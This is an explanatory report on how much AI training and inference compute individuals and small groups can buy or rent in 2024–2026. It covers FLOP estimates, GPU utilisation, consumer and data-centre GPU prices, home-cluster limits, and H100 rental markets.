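# How much AI compute individuals and small groups can buy, 2024–2026

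## How does money turn into AI compute?

AI compute is the arithmetic that computers do to create or run an AI model. Large companies buy it by the data centre, but individuals can buy it too. They can put a gaming graphics card in a home computer, rent a machine by the hour from a cloud company, or use a GPU marketplace, which lists machines from many hosts, from data centres to hobbyists. All three options use GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Engineers developed GPUs for video games, and AI researchers later found that they suited neural networks.

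The amount of compute a modest sum buys helps determine whether training powerful AI will stay confined to a few large organisations. Some regulation relies on the assumption that it will. One argument for rules based on training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, is that compute tracks cost, so the rules fall on the developers with the most money. If small groups could afford such training, regulators would be monitoring too few developers.

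### Units

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP measure the size of a job and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measure the speed of a chip, but many writers use "FLOPS" for either. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition in one fused step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, counts that step as two FLOP, as chip makers do when they report speed.

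A chip's speed depends on the number format it uses. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8, and the newest chips also handle 4-bit numbers. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. A quoted speed is therefore of little use without its format. For example, SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B200 at 9,000 trillion FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, about nine times the 16-bit speed of the older H100, but much of that difference comes from the format rather than the chip.

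The H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2022, is the usual reference point. Nvidia advertises a speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, noting that this assumes "sparsity", in which half the parameters in each small block are zero and the chip skips them. Ordinary training is dense, meaning it doesn't use sparsity, and its peak speed is half as high, at 989 trillion, or about 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s. Converting prices with the advertised figure would therefore double the estimate of how much compute each dollar buys.

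### What a model needs

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and includes later fine-tuning. Inference is the computation used to run the finished model. In both, a language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The standard estimates go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. That is the whole cost of inference, to a first approximation. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter ought to change, and which costs about twice as much as the forward one. The total is 6N per token, and a run over D tokens needs:

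training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan and colleagues left out a term for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, but omitting it makes little difference in practice. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues compared the short formula (3.8×10^25 FLOP) with a detailed count (4.06×10^25) and found a gap of about 6%. They would want a more detailed formula for a run that consisted mainly of very long texts.

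Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. For these models, N should count only the parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates that Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but activates 13 billion per token, took about 1.3×10^24 FLOP to train. Its estimate for Qwen3-8B, which has one-fiftieth of the parameters, is higher, at 1.7×10^24 FLOP, because its developers trained it on twice as many tokens.

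Reinforcement learning fits the formula badly. The model attempts tasks, software grades the attempts, and training strengthens what worked, which means much of the training compute goes to inference. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company had four to five GPUs generating attempts for every one that updated the model. Reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, or roughly 7 million GPU-hours, compared with 3.2 million for the initial training on text.

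### One hour of an H100

Customers rent compute by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak a job achieves. No real job runs at peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory, for messages from other chips, and for earlier steps to finish. Utilisation is usually calculated by multiplying tokens per second by the FLOP the model needs per token, then dividing by the peak. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that the activity meter a renter sees on screen can stay high while real utilisation drops, since a GPU that is busy moving data still registers as busy.

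The conversion is then:

FLOP = (dollars ÷ hourly price) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The bracket gives GPU-hours, and the 3,600 converts hours to seconds. One H100 running for an hour at 40% utilisation performs 3,600 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.4, or about 1.4×10^18 FLOP. At a reference rate of $3 per H100 GPU-hour, a round figure close to late-2026 prices, a dollar buys roughly 4.7×10^17 FLOP.

The 40% utilization figure is the least certain number in that chain, though it has decent support. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38% to 43% on up to 16,000 H100s, and Epoch AI treats 30% to 50% as typical of large runs. A small team can do better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 56% on 128 H100s. That run took 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days, which would cost about $47,000 at the reference rate. It delivered about 3.1×10^22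 FLOP, compared with 2.2×10^22 at 40% utilization.

Utilisation can also be much lower. Reflection trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens over 21.9 days, using 6,144 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Utilisation was 21% in steady running and 18% including the slow warm-up after each restart. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into work that contributed to the final model. The run stopped and recovered 103 times, and the company used the cluster for something else for part of the period. Overall, the chips delivered about 14% of their peak (18% × 77%).

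For the same Beam run, the parameter formula gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and the hardware formula, using the 14% utilisation, gives 3.6×10^24. The results agree to within a tenth, so the formulas are sound, and the risk is in guessing the utilisation wrongly beforehand. Someone who had planned the run at 40% utilisation would have expected nearly three times as much compute as it achieved.

A private customer with eight H100s and an ordinary dense model faces few of Reflection's problems, and 40% is a fair guess there. That figure is optimistic for a large mixture-of-experts run on new hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same two formulas to companies that must estimate their training compute, though a company may choose another method. The Commission accepts an error of 30% and counts every operation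 equally, regardless of number format. A developer with good logs can meet that margin, but a buyer estimating compute in advance is likely to have a larger error.

GPUs also differ in how close they come to their advertised peak speeds. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that a large matrix multiplication, about the easiest job for a GPU, reached only three-quarters of the advertised peak on Nvidia's L40S and about 70% on its DGX Spark desktop machine, but slightly exceeded it on the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Comparisons between cards based only on specification sheets can therefore be off by a quarter or more, even before accounting for software.

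### Why equal FLOP are not equal in use

Two machines with the same FLOP/s can differ completely in what they are able to run.

A user first needs enough memory to hold the model. Beam uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, but all of them must be in memory because the next token may need different ones. At 8 bits each, the parameters take up about 500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least seven H100s to load the model, however little text it will produce. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) notes that the model sets the required capacity.

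Training needs even more memory. Reflection kept 32-bit master copies of the parameters and 32-bit records for the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. With the common Adam optimiser, this takes about 14 bytes per parameter, including the 16-bit working copy. A 7-billion-parameter model with 14 gigabytes of weights would then need nearly 100 gigabytes to train, unless the software uses lower-precision numbers or moves some of the data out of GPU memory.

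Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, usually matters more than FLOP/s for generating text. Under the roofline model, as given in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a job runs at the lower of two speeds: the chip's peak speed, or the chip's bandwidth times the number of operations the job performs per byte read. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it must do about 295 operations on each byte to reach its peak speed. A model writing one answer for one user has to read all its active parameters for every token and does about one operation per byte.

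An H100's arithmetic units could in principle generate about 62,000 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format. However, its memory can supply the parameters only about 210 times per second, which limits a single user to about 210 tokens per second. Batching increases total output by letting many requests share each reading of the parameters. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that, for one audio model on one H100, batching raised output from 53 to about 5,700 tokens per second and utilisation from 0.1% to 10%, which is still a quarter of the 40% that is normal in training.

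Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, distinguish two phases of inference. Reading a prompt resembles training because the chip can process all the tokens at once, so FLOP/s often limit the speed. Writing the answer happens one token at a time, and memory limits the speed. The 2N estimate therefore gives a reasonable cost for reading long documents but far too low a cost for a single user who wants long answers.

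What a group of GPUs can do together depends on the links between them. In training, chips that share a model must exchange results at every step. H100s in the same server can do this at 900 gigabytes per second each over NVLink, compared with 128 over a standard PCIe connection. Links between racks can be slower still. Reflection's GPUs had 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth within a rack but 50 gigabytes per second between racks, so its engineers arranged the pretraining to keep the heaviest traffic within a rack. A thousand GPUs in a thousand houses have the same total FLOP/s as a thousand in one building, but they cannot do the same training run using ordinary methods.

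Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published on its *AI chips* page in November 2026, measures memory and inter-chip communication as well as FLOP/s. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while FLOP/s alone grew 2.6-fold. FLOP are still the best single unit for training, where utilisation varies less and the formulas are reliable. For inference, they are closer to an upper bound on what the chips can deliver.

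### Five budgets

The table lists five round sums, from a hobbyist's budget to a funded team's. It converts each sum to GPU-hours at the reference rate of $3 per GPU-hour. The last column shows how many machines those hours would run, and for how long.

| Budget | Who might spend it | H100 GPU-hours | For example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | An individual | 333 | 1 GPU for two weeks |
| $10,000 | A committed individual | 3,333 | 8 GPUs for 17 days |
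| $100,000 | A wealthy person or small group | 33,333 | 64 GPUs for 22 days |
| $1 million | A wealthy person or small group | 333,333 | 512 GPUs for 27 days |
| $10 million | A funded team | 3.3 million | 4,096 GPUs for 34 days |

The sums are for compute alone, without salaries or data, but they also have to cover failures. Published training figures normally describe only the final run, and Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators leave abandoned experiments out of the count. A team with $100,000 still has to pay for those experiments, so it will seldom put all of the money into one model.

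The scale stops at $10 million because a buyer with more than that is a company with investors, whatever its headcount, and not a small group. Even $10 million stretches the term, though it is tiny beside the spending of a frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, $10 million would cover a little over two hours.

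## What can a person buy and run at home?

The simplest way to own AI compute is to put a graphics card in a desktop computer. Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards run the same AI software as its data-centre chips, and the best of them can train small language models and run medium-sized ones. Workstation cards such as the RTX PRO 6000 fit the same slot and have more memory. A person can also buy a compact desktop, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark or Apple's Mac Studio, in which the processor and the GPU share one large pool of memory.

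| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Dense BF16 speed | Power | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 71 trillion FLOP/s | 350 W | $1,499 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 165 trillion | 450 W | $1,599 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 210 trillion | 575 W | $1,999 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell (2025) | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 504 trillion | 600 W | $8,565 |
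| DGX Spark (2025) | 128 GB, shared | 273 GB/s | about 125 trillion | 240 W | $3,999 |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra (2025) | up to 512 GB, shared | 819 GB/s | Apple gives no figure | 270 W | $9,499 with 512 GB |

An RTX PRO 6000 has about half the dense BF16 throughput of an H100, an RTX 5090 about a fifth, an RTX 4090 about a sixth, and an RTX 3090 about a fourteenth. The four cards' specifications come from Nvidia's papers on its Blackwell gaming chips and their workstation versions.

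### Why the advertised speeds are so much higher

NVIDIA's product page *GeForce RTX 5090* advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, 16 times the figure in the table. A factor of four comes from counting 4-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones, and a factor of two comes from sparsity. The remaining factor of two comes from accumulation, which buyers are more likely to overlook.

Matrix multiplication adds up long lists of products. Rounding errors build up in the running total unless the chip keeps it in a more precise format than the numbers being multiplied, so training software normally keeps it in 32 bits. GeForce cards do 16-bit multiplication at half speed when the total has 32 bits, which cuts the 5090 from 419 trillion FLOP/s to 210 trillion. The RTX PRO 6000 uses the same chip design without this penalty. It has about a tenth more cores and a slightly faster clock, which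 alone would make it 20% faster than the 5090. Because it also avoids the halving, it is 2.4 times as fast, though most of that difference would not show up in a comparison of gaming performance.

Gaming cards generate text faster than you would expect from their FLOP/s, because memory bandwidth limits the speed. Running an 8-billion-parameter model for a single user, an H100 generates about 210 tokens per second and a 5090 about 112. The 3090 reaches up to 58 and the 4090 up to 63, although the 4090 can do more than twice as much arithmetic per second, which helps explain why people still want the six-year-old 3090.

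By the same calculation, the DGX Spark reaches 17 tokens per second and the Mac Studio 51. Their advantage is memory capacity. A Mac Studio with 512 GB can hold a model with several hundred billion parameters at 4 bits each, which would otherwise need several workstation cards. Both machines are poor value for training. Nvidia advertises the Spark at a thousand trillion FLOP/s, but that is again a sparse 4-bit figure, and dividing it by eight gives the 125 trillion in the table. The GPU in Apple's M3 Ultra has no equivalent of the matrix units that give Nvidia's cards most of their speed.

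### What the hardware costs

In 2024 the best gaming card was the RTX 4090, which often sold for a few hundred dollars above its $1,599 list price. Used 3090s, which also have 24 GB of memory, sold for roughly $700 to $900. The RTX 5090 launched on 30 January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*, but few buyers paid that. Epoch AI described it that year as costing under $2,500, and PC Gamer found one for $2,500 on Amazon the week after a Prime Day sale.

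Conditions for buyers later got worse. TechSpot (2026) tracks the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries, and the American prices below for November 2025 to August 2026 come from its surveys. The last price is the lowest at the retailer Newegg on 15 November 2026, from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

| Date | Cheapest new RTX 5090 in the US | Peak BF16 FLOP/s per dollar |
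|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (list price) | $1,999 | 105 billion |
| November 2025 | $2,500 | 84 billion |
| February 2026 | $3,500 | 60 billion |
| April 2026 | $3,700 | 57 billion |
| July 2026 | $3,980 | 53 billion |
| August 2026 | $4,900 | 43 billion |
| November 2026 | $6,599 | 32 billion |

In November 2026, a dollar spent on this card bought less than a third as much speed as it would have at the list price, even though computing hardware normally gets cheaper as it ages.

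The $6,599 price was lower than in October, when the RTX 5090 had disappeared from Nvidia's own store and cost $8,500 on Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*. Prices have risen in Germany too. The cheapest 5090 there cost over €5,200 in September, about two and a half times the German list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). Cheaper cards have also become more expensive. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that prices across the graphics card market rose 35% in three months.

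Workstation cards also rose in price. Nvidia's own price for the RTX PRO 6000 went from $8,565 in March 2025 to $13,250 in June 2026 (Gizchina, *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Price Jumps to $13,250*, 2026), and then to $16,000 (TechSpot, *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000*). Thunder Compute (2026), which rents out GPUs, gives a range of $18,000 to $30,000 for the same card and $3,600 to $5,000 for a new RTX 4090. It has a commercial interest in making ownership look expensive, but its lowest price for the RTX 5090, $6,800, is close to Newegg's, so its other figures are probably not far off.

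The usual explanation is a shortage of memory chips, which AI data centres are buying in enormous quantities. TechSpot found in July that the price of DDR5, the standard memory for PCs, had more than quadrupled in eight months. Graphics card prices lagged behind because shops were still selling stock they had bought earlier. Nvidia, which sells its chips and memory to card makers as a bundle, had reportedly just raised the bundle price, and retail prices jumped within weeks.

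Memory accounts for only about a quarter of the RTX 5090's increase over list price, according to a rough estimate based on the RTX 5060 Ti. Nvidia sells that mid-range card with either 8 GB or 16 GB of memory, at list prices $50 apart. In August, TechSpot found a gap of $230 in American shops ($500 against $730), so 8 GB of graphics memory had gone up by about $180. The 5090 has 32 GB, so the same rise would add about $720 to its price. Its actual price that month was $2,900 above list.

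Most of the rest probably comes from scarcity and from AI buyers who will pay more than gamers. Nvidia's production choices may also matter. Rumours circulated in October that the company was ending 5090 production to free manufacturing capacity for AI accelerators. Tom's Hardware relayed reports that an Nvidia executive denied this but conceded that supplies were limited. The memory shortage could still matter more than the $720 suggests if it limits how many cards Nvidia can make as well as raising the cost of each one. Even if memory prices fell, the card wouldn't necessarily return to $2,500.

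In November 2025, $10,000 could buy four 5090s, but not the computer to put them in. A year later, it could buy one 5090 and a good computer, and was no longer enough for a new RTX PRO 6000. Buyers who mainly need memory have slightly better options. In July, TechSpot put the price of the RTX Pro 4500, a workstation card with 32 GB of memory but a much smaller chip than the 5090, at around $3,100.

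Used 3090s are harder to price in late 2026, though the shortage has probably made them more expensive too. Even at $1,600, double its earlier price, a 3090 would offer more FLOP/s per dollar than a new 5090, though it needs about 1.8 times as much electricity for the same work. Private buyers can also get the A100, the data-centre chip that preceded the H100, from resellers, but it is no bargain at the $12,000 to $29,000 that Thunder Compute gives for the 80 GB version.

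### One RTX 5090 for a year

Suppose someone buys an RTX 5090 and trains on it without a break for a year, at 35% utilisation. That is a little below the 40% used for rented H100s, to allow for restarts and for the small batches that 32 GB of memory imposes. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the card performs:

210×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 31.5×10^6 s ≈ 2.3×10^21 FLOP

A rented H100 would do the same work in about 1,620 hours, for about $4,900 at the reference rate of $3 per hour.

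The card draws 575 watts, which adds up to about 5,000 kilowatt-hours over the year. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the US average according to Thunder Compute, the electricity costs about $860, less than a fifth of the rental cost. The comparison with renting therefore depends mostly on what the buyer paid for the card and how long it is in use.

| Price of the card | FLOP per dollar, one year of use | FLOP per dollar, three years | Nonstop use needed to match rental |
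|---|---|---|---|
| $1,999 | 8.1×10^17 | 1.5×10^18 | 6 months |
| $2,500 | 6.9×10^17 | 1.4×10^18 | 7 to 8 months |
| $6,599 | 3.1×10^17 | 7.6×10^17 | 20 months |
| Rented H100 at $3 per hour | 4.7×10^17 | 4.7×10^17 | n/a |

At late-2026 prices, buying a card costs more than renting for one year of work, but less if the card is kept running for two. These figures exclude the rest of the computer. Adding $1,500 for other parts and another 150 watts to run them raises the break-even time from 20 months to about 26.

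But few people keep a home machine busy all the time. At 20 hours of use a week, a $6,599 card would take about 14 years to break even with renting, and by then it would be obsolete.

Thunder Compute calculates a shorter break-even time, about 6,200 hours or eight and a half months of continuous use, by comparing a $6,800 card with an A100 rented at $1.09 an hour. But it treats an hour on either chip as equal, although the A100 is about one and a half times as fast in dense BF16, and it ignores electricity. Both simplifications favor buying, even though the company rents out GPUs.

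Resale value is the main thing missing from the table. Someone who paid $2,500 for a card in November 2025 could probably have sold it at a profit a year later, when the same model cost $6,599 new. Someone who buys at $6,599 risks a loss, because a new generation of cards or an end to the shortage could greatly reduce the card's value.

The RTX PRO 6000 comes out slightly better than the 5090 on this measure. At $16,000, it takes about 18 months of nonstop use to break even with renting. Six would use nearly all of a $100,000 budget and deliver the equivalent of about 23,000 H100 GPU-hours in their first year, compared with the 33,000 that the same budget could rent.

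Renting can also finish a large job much sooner. The $4,900 that rents as much compute as a 5090 delivers in a year could pay for 64 H100s for about 25 hours. The 5090's owner would wait a year for the same result and find out about a setup mistake much later. Owning makes more sense for steady work in small pieces, such as fine-tuning small models or running a model all day, and for people whose data can't leave the building.

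### What stops a home cluster from growing

A standard American household circuit supplies 15 amps at 120 volts, or 1,800 watts, but the electrical code limits continuous loads to 80% of that, or 1,440 watts. Two RTX 5090s and their computer need about 1,350 watts, so a third card needs another circuit. European circuits typically carry about twice as much power and can run a few more cards.

Nvidia makes a Max-Q version of the RTX PRO 6000 that draws 300 watts instead of 600 and runs at 87% of the standard card's speed. Four of these could run on one American household circuit, with 384 GB of memory in total and almost the arithmetic speed of two H100s. They would cost about $64,000 if the Max-Q version sells for the same price as the standard one.

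An owner who needs more power can have an electrician install a heavier circuit, like those used for electric car chargers. A 240-volt, 50-amp circuit could continuously supply 9,600 watts, enough for about fifteen 5090s. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, as much as six portable heaters running constantly, so the room would need powerful air conditioning, which uses more electricity. Even a single 5090 runs hot. Thunder Compute cites reviewers who measured its memory at 88 to 90 °C under sustained load.

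Fifteen 5090s have about the arithmetic speed of three H100s but would be much harder to use together. Each 5090 has only 32 GB of memory. Ordinary training takes 14 bytes per parameter, so one card can hold a model of about 2.3 billion parameters, before counting the working data. The limit is 1.7 billion for the 24 GB cards and just under 7 billion for the RTX PRO 6000. Cards can share a larger model, but then they have to exchange intermediate results constantly.

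The links between cards in a home machine are slow. The RTX 3090 was the last top-end gaming card with an NVLink connector, which could join only two cards. The 4090, the 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 exchange data over the computer's PCIe slots. Even the newest PCIe slots are about a seventh as fast as the NVLink in an H100 server. Ordinary desktop processors also have too few PCIe lanes to give several cards full speed, so a machine with four or more cards needs a workstation or server processor.

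The problem gets much worse once the cards no longer fit in one computer. The common way to split training between computers is to give each one a full copy of the model and a share of the text. After every step, the computers average their corrections to the parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters in 16-bit format, each set of corrections is 4 GB.

Take a step of half a million tokens, which would keep a single 5090 busy for about 82 seconds. Two computers with one card each would need 41 seconds for the arithmetic, and then at least 32 seconds to exchange corrections over an ordinary home network running at one gigabit per second. With eight computers the arithmetic takes 10 seconds, but the exchange now takes 56, because each machine has to pass on more data. The eight-card cluster finishes a step in 66 seconds, hardly faster than the two-card one at 73. (Software can overlap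 some of the communication with the arithmetic, but it can't hide 56 seconds behind 10.)

A ten-gigabit network would cut the 56 seconds to under 6, and the DGX Spark has a 200-gigabit port for connecting to other Sparks. Training methods that exchange data less frequently also help, and projects that train over the internet depend on them. A home cluster for training small models is therefore quite feasible. A cluster for training models with tens of billions of parameters would amount to a small data centre without the fast links that make data centres efficient.

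Since the end of 2017, Nvidia's licence for the driver software of its GeForce gaming cards has excluded data-centre use, except for blockchain processing. People can still train AI on these cards at home, but a small company that outgrows its office would breach the licence by putting a rack of 5090s in a commercial data centre. It would have to buy RTX PRO cards or data-centre chips instead.

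## What does rented compute cost, and can small customers get it?

An H100 typically rented for about $3 an hour in late 2026. Sellers charged from under $1.50 to over $11 that year, and in the spring small customers could hardly find an H100 to rent.

### Who rents out GPUs, and on what terms

The large clouds, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, rent out GPUs alongside hundreds of other services. They charge the most and mainly serve companies that already keep their data and software there. Specialist GPU clouds, often called neoclouds, rent out little besides GPUs. Some of them, such as CoreWeave, mostly sign big contracts with AI companies, while Lambda, Runpod and Massed Compute also serve individuals. The best-known GPU marketplace is Vast.ai, which uses its *Rent GPUs* page to recruit both customers and the hosts who supply the GPUs. Marketplace prices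 are usually the lowest, but reliability depends on the host.

Prices also depend on how much the customer commits to. On-demand customers pay by the hour and stop when they like. Interruptible machines, which AWS calls spot instances, usually cost less because the seller can take them back at short notice. A training run on them has to save its progress often. Customers can also reserve machines for certain dates, usually by paying up front. Contracts run from a few months to five years, and the customer pays for every hour whether or not the GPUs are in use.

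The table shows how much these choices matter to someone with $10,000. The July prices are from IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), and the AWS price is from the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). The Massed Compute price is the company's own, as given in Mills's *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (2026).

| Offer | Price per H100-hour | GPU-hours for $10,000 |
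|---|---|---|
| Cheapest marketplaces and small clouds, July 2026 | $1.38 | 7,200 |
| Massed Compute, on demand, October 2026 | $2.73 | 3,700 |
| AWS, prepaid reservation, October 2026 | $5.97 | 1,700 |
| Google Cloud, on demand, July 2026 | $11.06 | 900 |

### The H100's price since 2023

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has tracked H100 rental prices since 2023. The figures below come from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page. The composite blends prices from all three kinds of seller and gives extra weight to the large clouds. The ranges in the other columns cover the middle half of the firm's surveyed prices.

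| Period | Composite | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | no figure | $2.65–3.30 |
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
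| April 2026 | no figure | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

Rental prices fell for two years as new sellers entered the market and the early shortage eased. By October 2025, a one-year contract cost about $1.70 per GPU-hour. The price then rose by almost 40% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Most people in the industry had expected it to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived.

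Over the same five months the composite fell slightly, from $2.84 to $2.80. Sellers of on-demand machines seldom change their prices, so when demand rises they run out of machines before they raise prices. In early 2026, posted prices were steady even though no machines were available.

Short-term prices then moved sharply in both directions. Ornn tracks completed rentals and sells financial products tied to them. An H100 contract based on its index reached a record $2.94 on 25 May and then slipped, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. Ornn's hourly price was $2.69 in early August. On 7 September it was $3.28, up 22% in a month, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

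In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals at specialist clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The index's latest reading, for 28 November, is $2.95 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

The reference rate of $3 is within this range. A dollar would buy about 9% more FLOP at $2.74 and 15% less at $3.53. Prices vary much more between sellers than from month to month.

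### Newer chips and gaming cards

Rents for newer data-centre chips have risen much faster than rents for the H100. The September prices below are from Ornn and the November prices are from EconoTimes. In the last column, I compare dense BF16 speed per dollar at the November prices, with the H100 set to 1.

| Chip | 7 September 2026 | 28 November 2026 | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | $2.95 | 1 |
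| H200 | $4.56 | $6.88 | 0.43 |
| B200 | $6.75 | $9.52 | 0.70 |
| B300 | no figure | $10.85 | 0.62 |

The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 141 GB of faster memory instead of 80 GB. It cost about 40% more to rent than the H100 in September and more than twice as much by late November. Buyers are probably paying for the memory. The four-year-old H100 is therefore the best value of these chips for a small team training an ordinary model.

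At $1.46 an hour, an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card gives almost exactly as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100. That was its typical price on Runpod and Vast.ai on 14 November, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. Massed Compute asked $2.19 for the same card in October. These cards lack NVLink, so they suit jobs that fit on a single card.

Gaming cards can be cheaper still. An RTX 5090 provides more arithmetic per dollar than an H100 at the reference rate if it rents for less than about 64 cents an hour. The threshold is 50 cents for an RTX 4090 and 22 cents for an RTX 3090. In September 2026, the lowest listings in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* were far below these thresholds, at 13.8 cents for a 5090, 6 cents for a 4090 and 3.9 cents for a 3090.

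Few people will get those prices for long. At the average American electricity price, a 4090 at full power uses nearly 8 cents of electricity an hour and a 3090 about 6 cents, so the hosts would lose money on every hour of heavy use. These listings may come from places with very cheap power, or from owners taking whatever they can get for an idle card they can reclaim at any time. More typical offers for a 4090 in 2025 were roughly 35 to 70 cents an hour, about as good a deal as renting an H100.

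### Why published prices disagree

There is no official price for an hour of GPU time. CF Benchmarks (2026) launched an H100 index in July, citing the lack of a widely established reference price.

Good sources can differ widely on the price of renting a B200. In early December, Ornn put it at $8.92 an hour and SemiAnalysis at $6.62, according to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026). Ornn counts completed rentals. SemiAnalysis uses listings for its B200 index, without the surveys of contract prices that it adds for the H100. It also rejects implausible jumps and carries old prices forward when a seller's data is missing. In a rising market, that method should give a lower and smoother figure. Over the previous three months, Ornn's index rose 40% and SemiAnalysis's rose 20%.

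Even two indexes of completed rentals can differ. The index that stood at $2.74 in mid-October had risen 4.6% in 30 days, so it was at about $2.62 in mid-September, nine days after Ornn's reading of $3.28. Either the price of renting an H100 fell by a fifth in those nine days, which is possible given how much it had swung in August, or the indexes cover different sellers and weight them differently.

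Averages over many chips can hide the price trend. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks posted prices at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The median for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. However, that group also includes the much cheaper A100 and L40S, and its median changes whenever sellers add or withdraw listings.

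Buyers' guides are the least reliable sources, because many date from late 2025, when rents were lowest. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) described a 64% fall in H100 rents, from $8 in late 2024 to $2.85, and was still online in September 2026. It also gives an index price of $3.06 for September 2024, so the $8 was probably a large cloud's list price rather than what most customers paid.

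Publishers also update old guides only partly. IntuitionLabs first published its comparison in October 2025, and a version with 2026 in its title still opens by describing how cheap H100s have become. Its July guide lists $12.29 as the highest on-demand price, which probably predates AWS's cut of about 44% to its H100 prices in June 2025. That cut would lower $12.29 to $6.88, close to the highest price on IntuitionLabs' other list, $6.98.

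### How many GPUs a new customer can get

In early 2026, availability mattered more than price. On-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, according to SemiAnalysis, and customers who had machines kept them. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Some of the largest specialist clouds had stopped renting out single servers, and some tenants were subletting parts of their clusters. Customers were competing to pay $14 an hour per B200 for AWS spot machines, which are normally a cheap way to rent. Buyers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

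Most small buyers couldn't have afforded a one-year contract at the low prices that appear in news reports. At $2.35 an hour, one H100 for a year costs about $20,600, and the usual server of eight costs about $165,000. A budget of $100,000 can't cover one server, and $1 million would pay for six. SemiAnalysis' contract prices are for customers who pay 25% in advance, or about $41,000 for one server.

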